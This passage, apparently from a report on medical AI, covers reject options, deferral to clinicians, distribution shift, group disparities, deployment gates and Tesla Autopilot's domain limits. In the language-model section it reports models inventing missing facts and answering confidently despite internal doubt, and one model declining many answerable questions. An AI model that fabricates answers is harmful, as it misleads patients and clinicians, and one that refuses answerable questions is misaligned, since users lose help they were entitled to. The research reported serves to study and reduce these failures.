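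The procedure also counts all errors alike, which is a problem for the skin network. If 3% of lesions are cancers, a tool that called every lesion benign would have a 3% error rate and meet a 5% target while missing every cancer. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of missed cases and false alarms to later work. The network could apply the same bound to the lesions that the tool discharges. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of these are cancers, it would need 598 discharged lesions with no cancer among them, for a threshold fixed in advance.

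Even that would not show that the tool meets the 95% sensitivity floor. Suppose the tool discharged 5,000 of the 7,000 referrals with lighter skin, and 0.5% of those lesions were cancers. It would have missed 25 of the group's 210 cancers, so its sensitivity would be at most 88%. The network therefore has to check sensitivity against the floor again with the thresholds in place.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

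Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. An early melanoma and a harmless mole may look the same in a photograph, so the best possible model would give both diagnoses a substantial probability. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two causes of ambiguity that more training data will not remove. The input may lack the information needed to settle the question, or the type of model may be too simple to represent the true pattern, like a straight line fitted to a curve.

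Unfamiliar cases need a different test, which the survey calls novelty rejection. They arise because the training set can't contain every possible situation, cameras break, and people sometimes alter images to fool a model. Most classifiers learn the boundary between the classes but not what a normal input looks like. If a photograph of a carpet falls far on the benign side of the boundary, the classifier will label it benign with high confidence, and a rejection rule based on that confidence would accept it.

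A developer can detect the carpet image by measuring how closely a new image resembles the training images and declining it if it has few near neighbours. This check misses the early melanoma, which resembles hundreds of training images. Some models estimate the joint probability of images and diagnoses and can detect both problems, but they are hard to build for inputs as complex as photographs. A product usually needs a separate check for each problem, and each check's test set must include examples of that problem.

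The reason for a rejection should also determine what happens next. If the tool rejects a photograph because it shows a carpet, a dermatologist can see the mistake and ask for a photograph of the skin. But a dermatologist may be no better than the tool at diagnosing an ambiguous mole from a photograph, because the photograph doesn't contain the answer. That patient needs a physical examination or a biopsy.

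### Building the rejector

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejectors by how they connect to the predictor. A separate rejector filters out cases before they reach the predictor. A hospital can add one to any product, and staff can easily tell why the system declined a case. It suits blurred or unfamiliar photographs but is usually weaker on ambiguous ones, because it has no access to the predictor's output.

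A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output. The threshold procedure above is an example, since it needs only the predictor's confidence score. It can also be added to a finished model, which matters in medicine, where hospitals often can't alter a product that a regulator has authorised. However, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) point out in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* that confidence thresholds may fail when the scores don't match the true probabilities, which is common.

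An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, and the developer trains the two together. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) built a neural network of this kind and reported consistently lower risk at a given coverage. The risk is lower because training focuses the predictor on the cases it will answer. But the developer has to design and train a new model, and a later change to the rejector can also change the diagnoses, so the skin network would then have to retest the whole tool.

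A separate rejector sometimes works better than adding "decline" to the predictor as an extra label. Mao and colleagues construct a problem in which two classes are equally likely on one side of a line, while on the other side a second line separates them perfectly. A linear rejector can handle the first line and a linear predictor the second, but a single linear model with the extra label can't reproduce that solution. In their experiments on three small image datasets, training a rejector after the predictor consistently beat the best existing methods that used an extra label.

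Training a language model itself to decline problems can work better than adding a separate component, but it can also damage the model's abilities. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small open models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to both choices. On mathematics, add-on components that left the original model unchanged scored 0.62–0.73, while reinforcement learning on the model itself scored 0.84–0.85 and preserved its problem-solving ability. Models trained simply to output the correct decision kept, on average, only about a third of their original performance in mathematics.

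### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejection, as if the person who takes over never made mistakes. If the network's dermatologists miss 10% of cancers, and we ignore their false alarms, a review has an expected loss of 0.5 + 10p instead of 0.5, where p is the probability of cancer. The threshold for discharge rises only from 0.5% to 0.56%, but the threshold for direct referral falls from 50% to about 4.5%. For a lesion with a 10% chance of cancer, the expected loss is now 1.5 for a review, because the dermatologist might wrongly dismiss the lesion, and 0.9 for a direct referral for biopsy.

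Dermatologists don't miss the same share of every kind of cancer, so a better rejector would estimate their errors case by case. Researchers call this learning to defer. If all errors cost the same, the system should hand over a case when

P(model wrong) > P(human wrong) + c,

where both probabilities are for that case and c is the cost of the human's time. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, which aimed to make human and model jointly more accurate and fair. Mozannar and Sontag followed in 2020 with a method for training the predictor and the rejector together.

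A system that models human errors can keep a difficult case because the human would do worse, or hand over an easy one because the human would do better. This is useful when the human and the model are better at different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%.

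Google and DeepMind researchers built the best-known medical example, Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow (CoDoC). According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), it learns from the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It doesn't use the image or change the diagnostic AI.

CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, and defers to the clinician where the clinician does better. It typically accepts the AI's decision at very low and very high scores and defers in between. Few past cases are cancers, so the raw counts vary widely from one score to the next and many different thresholds fit them equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts first. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled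 diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* that smoothing made little difference with plenty of data but helped when there were fewer than 1,000 cases.

They tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this full process, it matched the radiologists' cancer detection while reducing recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. With a different setting, it raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% without a meaningful loss of specificity. These sensitivities are low because the count includes cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic AI performed worse, although it had no information about age.

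Deferral can't help if the human has nothing to add. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Dhaka. It improved three of them. For the other two, even a deferral rule trained on the test answers, with up to ten separate score ranges for deferral, gained almost nothing, so no rule based on those systems' scores could have helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

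### Deferral with working radiologists

CoDoC's results come from old records and depend on the assumption that radiologists would have given the same opinions if they had seen only the deferred cases. Radiologists might become more suspicious if they knew that the software had not cleared any of the mammograms they were reading. A prospective trial was needed to show how such a system performs in a working service.

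Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. It tested gatekeeper triage, which used a fixed rule for low-risk examinations and, unlike CoDoC, did not model the radiologists' errors. Every examination went through both ordinary double reading and the AI strategy. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations under the AI strategy. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, and the strategy failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate.

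The strategy also included AI support for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from the triage. Detection rates leave out any cancer that neither strategy found. Such missed cancers are a concern in the examinations that no radiologist read under the AI strategy, and only longer follow-up can reveal them.

A more cautious design uses the score to decide how much human attention each case gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software decided which ones got a second reader. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports 44% less reading and 29% more cancers detected, with no increase in false positives. The skin network could use its score the same way for adults with darker skin, whose results a dermatologist has to review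 anyway.

The evidence for modelling human errors case by case is weaker. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty and reached the same accuracy score for detecting fluid around the lungs while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%. But most such research simulates the human expert. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists each. Ordinary learning to defer was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone and slightly below the 92.3% for radiologists with AI assistance.

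Sun and colleagues then added a third choice, deferring to a radiologist who is also shown the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions deferred. The dataset is small, and they had to pool the radiologists' opinions into a single imaginary expert. They found similar gains on two larger datasets, but simulated the AI's answers and the effect of its advice.

The rejector reached the same 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. That input doesn't distinguish one patient's X-ray from another's, so the rejector had to treat every case of a given finding alike. A fixed table assigning each finding to the AI, to a radiologist or to a radiologist with AI advice would therefore have achieved the whole improvement. A hospital could write such a table into the label, and should try it before buying a rejector that assesses each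 image.

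## Where declining fails: new conditions, unequal groups and language models

A rejector declines cases based on a score, using a threshold set on labelled cases. This can fail when new cases come from a different setting, or when the model is confidently wrong about one group of patients. Language models add another problem, because common ways of grading them reward an answer over "I don't know".

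### New conditions

Suppose the skin network wants the tool to answer at least 70% of cases, with at most 5% of its answers wrong. The network sets the threshold on labelled photographs, 90% from hospital cameras and 10% from smartphones. The tool answers 80% of the hospital-camera photographs, and 2% of those answers are wrong. It answers 50% of the smartphone photographs, and 10% of those answers are wrong. Overall, it answers 77% of cases and 2.5% of its answers are wrong, so it meets both targets.

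The network then opens community clinics, where half the photographs come from phones. The tool performs exactly as before on each kind of photograph, but because the mix has changed, it misses both targets: it now answers only 65% of cases, and 5.1% of its answers are wrong.

This is a mild kind of distribution shift, called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the error rate for each kind of input doesn't. The network can still use the old labels if it reweights them. Phone photographs are five times as common in the clinics as in the labelled set, so each labelled phone photograph counts five times.

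In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues work out how much data an operator needs to guarantee both targets under covariate shift. The tool must answer at least a share b of new cases, and at most a share a of its answers can be wrong. Checking the first target takes only unlabelled photographs from the new clinics, because the operator can run the tool on them and count how many it answers. Checking the second takes diagnoses, and if nobody has diagnosed the new cases yet, the only source is the old labelled set.

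Reweighting makes the old labelled set much less informative than most sets of its size. Of 1,000 labelled photographs, 100 come from phones. The tool answers 50 of those and gets five wrong. These five errors make up about three-quarters of the estimated errors in the new clinics. One more wrong answer on a phone photograph would raise the estimated error rate from 5.1% to 5.8%.

The coverage floor stops the tool from retreating to its easiest cases. Let the frontier be the largest share of new cases that the tool could answer while keeping its error rate at or below a. If b is above the frontier, more data can't help, and the operator needs a better tool or a lower floor. If b is below it, call the gap between them s. Up to constants and logarithms, the operator then needs

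n ∝ b / (κs)² labelled old cases and m ∝ b / s² unlabelled new cases,

where κ is how far the error rate on the last cases before the frontier exceeds a. For example, with b = 0.6, s = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, the two expressions come to 6,000 and 240. Halving the gap quadruples both. An operator who sets the floor as high as the tool can bear therefore pays heavily to prove that the tool meets it, mostly in labels.

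These formulas assume that the operator knows the weights exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid method can be relied on to certify the tool, however much data there is. Their practical version also assumes that only the shares of different kinds of input, such as hospital and phone photographs, can change. The operator lists these kinds in advance, then estimates the weights from samples.

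Liu and colleagues audited both versions on 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each. The method certified the tool in 583 settings when the weights were known exactly, but in only eight when they were estimated. Neither version issued a false certificate. A naive method that treated its estimates as exact certified the tool in every setting, and in 662 of them its certificates were false significantly more often than the permitted 5% of runs.

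In one setting, the version with estimated weights needed about a million samples to certify the tool every time, 64 times as many as the version with known weights. Some of that difference comes from other details of the two methods. With about a million samples, the version with estimated weights always certified the tool when there were four kinds of input, did so 72% of the time with eight, and never did with 16 or more. A hospital that wants to allow for many cameras, clinics and skin tones at once will quickly run out of data.

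They also tested the practical version on a real shift, in which two language models answered questions about news articles using a threshold set on questions about Wikipedia passages. The targets were to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of answers wrong. The method did not certify either model in any of the 2,000 runs. The labels for the news questions, which the method had not used, suggest that this was correct. At a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. The naive method certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, with an actual error rate of 28%.

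Reweighting can't help with inputs that have no counterpart in the old data. Lawal and colleagues tested this on engineering problems such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the training set. Only one of their 12 methods could decline cases, and it reweighted old data in much the same way. Under the most severe shift, it declined 85% of cases on average. Giving it the exact weights made no difference, because there were too few relevant old cases to reweight. For the few concrete cases it still answered, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

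Under shift, a model's confidence can also be useless for deciding when it should decline. *SHIFT-JEV* tested small open language models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort customers' messages to a bank. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 73% on familiar tasks to 18% on the bank messages, while its confidence stayed high. Even after fine-tuning, it was wrong in 30–60% of the decisions it was most confident about (the top 5%), both on the bank messages and on a set of financial tweets. No confidence threshold could have made the model both useful and safe on those two datasets.

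When the threshold for answering was certified on familiar tasks to keep errors below 5%, the smaller of the two main models answered none of the shifted inputs and the larger answered 1.4%. The system also declined every familiar input in five of six runs, so the shift was not the main reason. The certification data contained so few answered cases that the observed error rate had to be below about 2–3% to certify a true rate below 5%. Adding data from two more tasks raised the share of inputs answered to 18% and 50%, but the error rate exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger.

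Declining inputs that look unlike the old data would have helped little in these tests, because distance from the old data predicted errors barely better than chance. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models made confident mistakes on some familiar-looking ones. Calibrating one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on different tasks, then applying the stricter one everywhere, worked better. At a 10% error target, this reduced the number of tests over the target from 4 to 3 for the smaller model and from 6 to 2 for the larger, whose coverage fell from 60% to 53%. The rule came from a later analysis of the same results, so it needs a new test.

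The most dependable remedy is to label cases from the new setting. The network could have dermatologists diagnose the first several hundred lesions from the community clinics and use those diagnoses to set a new threshold. This delays the savings at each new site, but it doesn't require assuming how the site differs from the old ones.

### Unequal groups

Declining can also make a tool less fair without any change in conditions. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with a quantity called the margin. A prediction's margin is the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, the model answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is −τ or below, and declines in between. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin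 of x or less, the accuracy among answered cases is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Raising the threshold removes both right and wrong answers, so its effect on accuracy depends on which it removes faster. The table below assumes that each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the groups differ only in their average margin.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no declining | Share answered at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
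|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84.1% | 52% | 95.6% |
| B | 0.25 | 59.9% | 33% | 68.2% |
| C | −0.25 | 40.1% | 33% | 31.8% |

Declining raises accuracy in group B, but it raises accuracy more in group A, so the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. It lowers accuracy in group C because most of the confident answers there are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this general kind, a higher threshold raises accuracy if the group starts above 50% and lowers it if the group starts below.

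The harm may not show up at all in an average. If nine in ten patients belong to group A and the rest to group C, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91% at τ = 1, but group C then accounts for more than half of the remaining errors.

Groups like C arise when a model relies on a shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

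Jones and colleagues tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models were known to learn such shortcuts. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models declined more cases. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell in a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the models had to identify hair colour. In three others, including the chest X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In the fifth, where the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

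They also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-served group. CoDoC's extra deferrals for older women showed that this result is avoidable, but the operator has to check for it, using each group's results with and without declining.

Jones and colleagues tested closing the accuracy gap between groups before adding the reject option. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise error on whichever group it is doing worst on. The groups had similar accuracy before the models declined any cases, and declining improved accuracy for all of them, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The developer needs to know each training example's group, so the method cannot be used for groups that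 nobody has recorded or by hospitals that buy a finished product.

A hospital can instead set a separate threshold for each group. Statistical methods can guarantee the error rate within every group, and *SHIFT-JEV* cites recent work showing that a guarantee for the whole population can fail within a single group. Separate thresholds would help group B, whose accuracy rises as the model declines more, but not group C, whose accuracy falls. The hospital would have to exclude group C. Each group also needs enough labelled cases of its own, and a shortage of such cases already limited testing.

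The skin network can at least process images of the six nail and mucous-membrane cancers that the tool missed. A reject option might have caught them if the tool gave all six a borderline score, but if it classified them as benign with high confidence, only a rule against using the tool on such lesions would have helped.

### Language models and "I don't know"

A chat model usually declines in words, by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for missing details. Whether it does so depends largely on its training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to guess because of how they are usually tested. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Of the ten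 popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates the result with a question about the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. The question asked the model to respond only if it knew the date, but the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer then earns

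p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should guess only if it is more than 90% sure. This is Chow's rule with a declining cost of 1 − t. Stating the target matters because a hospital and a quiz app need different ones, and a model that adjusts to the stated target can serve both. They want established benchmarks to adopt such scoring, since a separate test of honesty carries little weight if every major leaderboard still rewards guessing.

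*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models declined to answer when they should. It uses more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to express this.

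The models did worst on MediQ, a set of medical questions, where they almost never declined when they should have. This is a serious weakness for consumer health tools because users often leave out symptoms, as they did in the Oxford trial.

Those models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the best current ones do much better. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of difficult factual questions, which it scores by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. At its launch in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the top score is 54, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

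The best models differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and failed to commit to an answer on about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, and its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. About 24% of the answers Fable gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. A hospital choosing by accuracy alone would pick Fable, even though its answers are wrong more than three times as often.

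The benchmark's penalty of one point per error corresponds to a confidence target of only 50%. A 90% target requires a nine-point penalty, which would give Carbon a score of about 18 and Fable about −130. Either model might decline more often, though, if its instructions stated that penalty.

Tests in which the needed evidence is missing also show progress. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models questions about satellite images, including 12 that the available evidence could not settle. Ten models each declined in at least 30 of 36 attempts at those questions, but Gemini 3 Flash declined in only five. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), leading models answered 8.5–11.3% of questions whose answer was not in the passage provided, while open models without extra training answered 29–51%. Fine-tuning reduced the open models' mistakes.

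Some models now decline too often. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Astra declined 39% of answerable recognition questions, mostly without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined only 4–5% of these, and each still declined in 35 of the 36 attempts at unanswerable questions. A model can therefore avoid answering most unanswerable questions without declining as many answerable ones as Astra did.

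A model can also decline often without being much more likely to decline when a question has no right answer among its options. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to decline. When the right answer was present, the models declined between 0% and 63% of the time. Replacing it with another wrong answer raised those rates by only five percentage points on average.

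The small change is partly explained by models not knowing the right answer, since they then can't detect that it has been removed. That explanation doesn't work for OpenAI's Astra, the most cautious of the eight models. When the right answer was present, Astra answered 37% of the time, and the published figures imply that about nine in ten of those answers were right. When the right answer was removed, it still answered 26% of the time, and all of those answers were wrong. Its caution worked well on normal questions but gave little protection when the options changed. However, language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

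Developers can train models to decline better. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) follows much the same logic as Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Its prompts state how much risk is acceptable, and the model is rewarded for saying "I don't know" by an amount that matches that risk level. A hospital that can't retrain a model has fewer options. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt made models decline more often but did not fix their reasoning about uncertainty. Yang and colleagues found that prompting alone did not make small open models reliable at deciding which problems to hand over. The hospital should therefore test the exact model and prompt it will use, on both answerable questions and questions with missing information.

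### Why the network still needs fixed limits

If the network dropped its rule about children, it would have to rely on the tool to decline lesions the tool can't judge. Without labelled cancers in children, the network can't set a threshold for declining and has no old cases to reweight. It can apply the existing rule without this data because the rule depends only on date of birth.

A similar problem arises for adults with darker skin. The tool missed none of their cancers in the test, so there is no evidence on whether its confidence drops before it makes a mistake. Until there are more cases, it is safer for a dermatologist to review every result than only those the tool flags as uncertain. As labelled cases accumulate, the network can replace a group's fixed limit with a threshold tested on that group.

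A chat model can be restricted by fixing its task. If a hospital's software sends the model only clinical notes for billing, the hospital doesn't have to rely on the model to decline a patient's question about chest pain.

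## Enforcing the limits in a working product

The hospital network now has a label for its skin tool and a threshold at which the tool declines a case. Neither would stop a busy nurse from sending the tool a photo of a toenail. To enforce the label, the network has to set up its software and procedures so that a case outside the permitted use goes to a person and gets no answer from the tool.

### Why a label ranks last

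Makers of medical devices manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971, which ranks the ways to reduce a risk by preference. The maker first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design. If some risk remains, the maker adds protective measures, such as guards, alarms or automatic cut-offs. Warnings, instructions and training come last. The European Union's medical device regulation sets the same order and includes contraindications in the last category. The EU's AI Act ranks the controls on high-risk systems in a similar way.

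A label alone is therefore the weakest control. It leaves the hazard in place and works only when users read, remember and follow it, and many doctors who prescribed cisapride did not follow that drug's label. Software that checks the patient's date of birth against the label would be a protective measure. Connecting the tool only to the queue of adult referrals would go further, because no child's photograph could then reach it. That comes close to safe design, though the two categories are hard to distinguish in software, where both controls may be a few lines of code that somebody can change.

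ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a protective measure creates new risks. For example, a gate that stops a photograph can delay a cancer diagnosis if nobody notices.

### The gates

A photograph in the running example would pass through these gates in order.

| Gate | What it checks | In the skin network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can buy the product or log in | Trained staff at clinics that have a dermatologist |
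| Place and equipment | Site, camera, software version, settings | Only the combinations in the vendor's test |
| Eligibility | The patient and the task | Date of birth, body site and measured skin tone |
| Input | Whether the image is usable | Blocks blurred pictures and pictures of something other than skin |
| Rejector | Whether the tool should answer | Declines borderline and unfamiliar lesions |
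| Output | Whether the answer may take effect | "Benign" leads to discharge only for adults with lighter skin |
| Hand-off | Who takes a stopped case, and by when | A dermatologist's queue, with the reason attached |

The order of the gates affects the records but not which cases the tool answers, because a case has to pass every gate to get an answer. If the rejector ran before the eligibility check, it would log some children's photographs as "uncertain image", and the network would undercount how often staff send children to the tool.

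The gate that checks place and equipment should also lock the settings. UK police chiefs could quickly undo the stricter face-recognition threshold because they controlled the setting. A clinic that wants a different threshold for the skin tool should have to ask whoever approved the label.

Software should check eligibility using fields that staff already fill in for other purposes, such as the date of birth in a hospital record, which is nearly always right. A box asking whether the patient is over 18 adds little protection beyond the printed label, since a user in a hurry can tick it without reading. If a field needed for the check is empty, the software should not proceed with the case.

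Body site is less reliable than age because staff have to enter it for each lesion. Suppose they record 5% of nail and mucous-membrane lesions under another site, such as "hand". Then 1.5 of the 30 cancers a year in that group would reach the tool, which would miss about one every three years. Without the gate, it would miss six a year.

Six Canadian hospitals have installed a platform with several of these gates. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, which is open-source software that sits between a hospital's image archive and its AI models. Each model in the platform's registry has a file of eligibility rules and a label describing its intended use, eligible population, results by subgroup and known failures. The platform doesn't show clinicians results from a model without a label. The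 software usually checks the archive every minute, reads the data attached to each new study, and sends the study only to models whose rules it meets.

Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform created 607 jobs at the Montreal Heart Institute for three models that read angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. It stopped 92 of them (15%) before the model ran, all because the study contained no diagnostic angiogram. The staff's worklist shows the reason whenever a model doesn't run.

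That check only establishes that the right kind of image is present. One of the three models, CathEF, estimates how well the heart pumps, and it did worse when the blockage causing the patient's symptoms was in the right coronary artery. The data attached to an image wouldn't normally record which artery is responsible, so the hospital can print this limit on the label but can't easily enforce it in advance. A count of blocked jobs also leaves out unsuitable studies that got through, and the hospital would have to check a sample of completed jobs by hand to find them.

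Gates also depend on correct labels. When Kadoury and colleagues audited the registry, they found several models with missing files and a label that named the wrong type of image. None of the affected models had reached clinical display. A gate that relied on the wrong label would have blocked suitable images and let unsuitable ones through.

Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose a stricter registry for hospitals that link several AI tools. They point out that a written framework can't itself block an invalid input or an off-label use. In their design, the software blocks unregistered tools and any use of a registered tool outside its stated purpose. For instance, it could block a CT screening tool when the scan's settings fall outside the range on which developers validated the tool. A language model may suggest the next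 step in a patient's care, but the software checks that step against fixed rules before allowing it.

Two tools that work well separately can still fail together, for example if they were designed for different units or populations. Xu and colleagues therefore want separate evidence for each combination of tools. Their proposal is an architecture with no results from patients, but the skin network could immediately adopt its requirement that every gate have a defined trigger, a defined response, an owner and an entry in the log.

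Output checks are easiest when the task is narrow. If a hospital uses a chat model only to suggest billing codes, software can discard anything that isn't a valid code. This blocks a paragraph of medical advice, but a person still has to catch valid codes for the wrong illness.

Every gate also stops some patients the tool could have served. If each of the six gates before the hand-off wrongly stops 3% of eligible cases, and the mistakes are independent, only 0.97⁶, or about 83%, get through. The rest go to the hand-off, so somebody must have time to see them.

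### Block by default or allow by default

Gates need a default for cases that their rules don't mention. An allowlist blocks these cases, while a blocklist allows them. American drug law applies an allowlist to what companies may promote, but is closer to a blocklist for what doctors may prescribe.

Suppose a patient has a lesion inside an old burn scar, and the vendor didn't test the tool on scars. If the tool uses a blocklist of children, nails and mucous membranes, it will answer even though nobody knows how well it works on scars. If it uses an allowlist of the kinds of skin in the test, it will decline, and a dermatologist will spend ten minutes on a patient the tool might have handled well.

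The blocklist's mistake is harder to notice, because the answer about the scar looks like any other. An allowlist's mistakes appear in the log and in complaints from clinicians, so the network can count the blocked cases and test the tool on the most common kinds. But an allowlist that is too narrow encourages people to go around it. A doctor whose hospital allows a chat model only for billing may paste patients' notes into a personal account, where the hospital has no gates.

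Allowlists can also admit more cases than their designers intended. An entry such as "adult, forearm, lighter skin" covers every rare disease that can appear on an adult's forearm, so the tool still needs a rejector.

An allowlist is better for the skin tool, because the list of tested uses is short and a missed cancer can kill. A blocklist makes more sense for a general chat model, whose users ask for thousands of harmless things that no developer could list in advance. But people ask the same model about both recipes and chest pain, and a developer who wants different defaults for the two first needs software that can reliably tell them apart.

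### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

An automated car is built for a certain set of conditions, called its operational design domain. What happens at the edge of that domain depends on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 4, the car drives itself within its domain and must stop safely on its own if it can't continue.

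Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the system's steering function, was for controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic. But drivers could activate it on many other roads. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a truck turning across a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other car makers add safeguards to keep Level 2 driver-assistance systems within the conditions they were designed for. By February 2020 the other five had replied, but Tesla had not. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Florida in a very similar crash. Tesla told the board's investigators that domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

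The board had found that the driver in the 2016 crash relied too heavily on the automation. This weakens Tesla's position, which would be reasonable if drivers always watched the road and could therefore correct the car's mistakes anywhere. General Motors showed that stricter limits were technically possible in 2017, when it launched Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that worked only on divided highways the company had mapped and used a camera to check whether the driver was looking ahead.

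The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can require recalls, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021. It later reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

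The update still let drivers use Autosteer on those other roads. In ISO 14971's terms, Tesla had added louder alarms and a penalty but left the hazard in the design. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate. Crashes had continued after its release, and drivers could reverse part of it.

The best-known lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver, George McGee, bent down to pick up his phone while Autopilot was on. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

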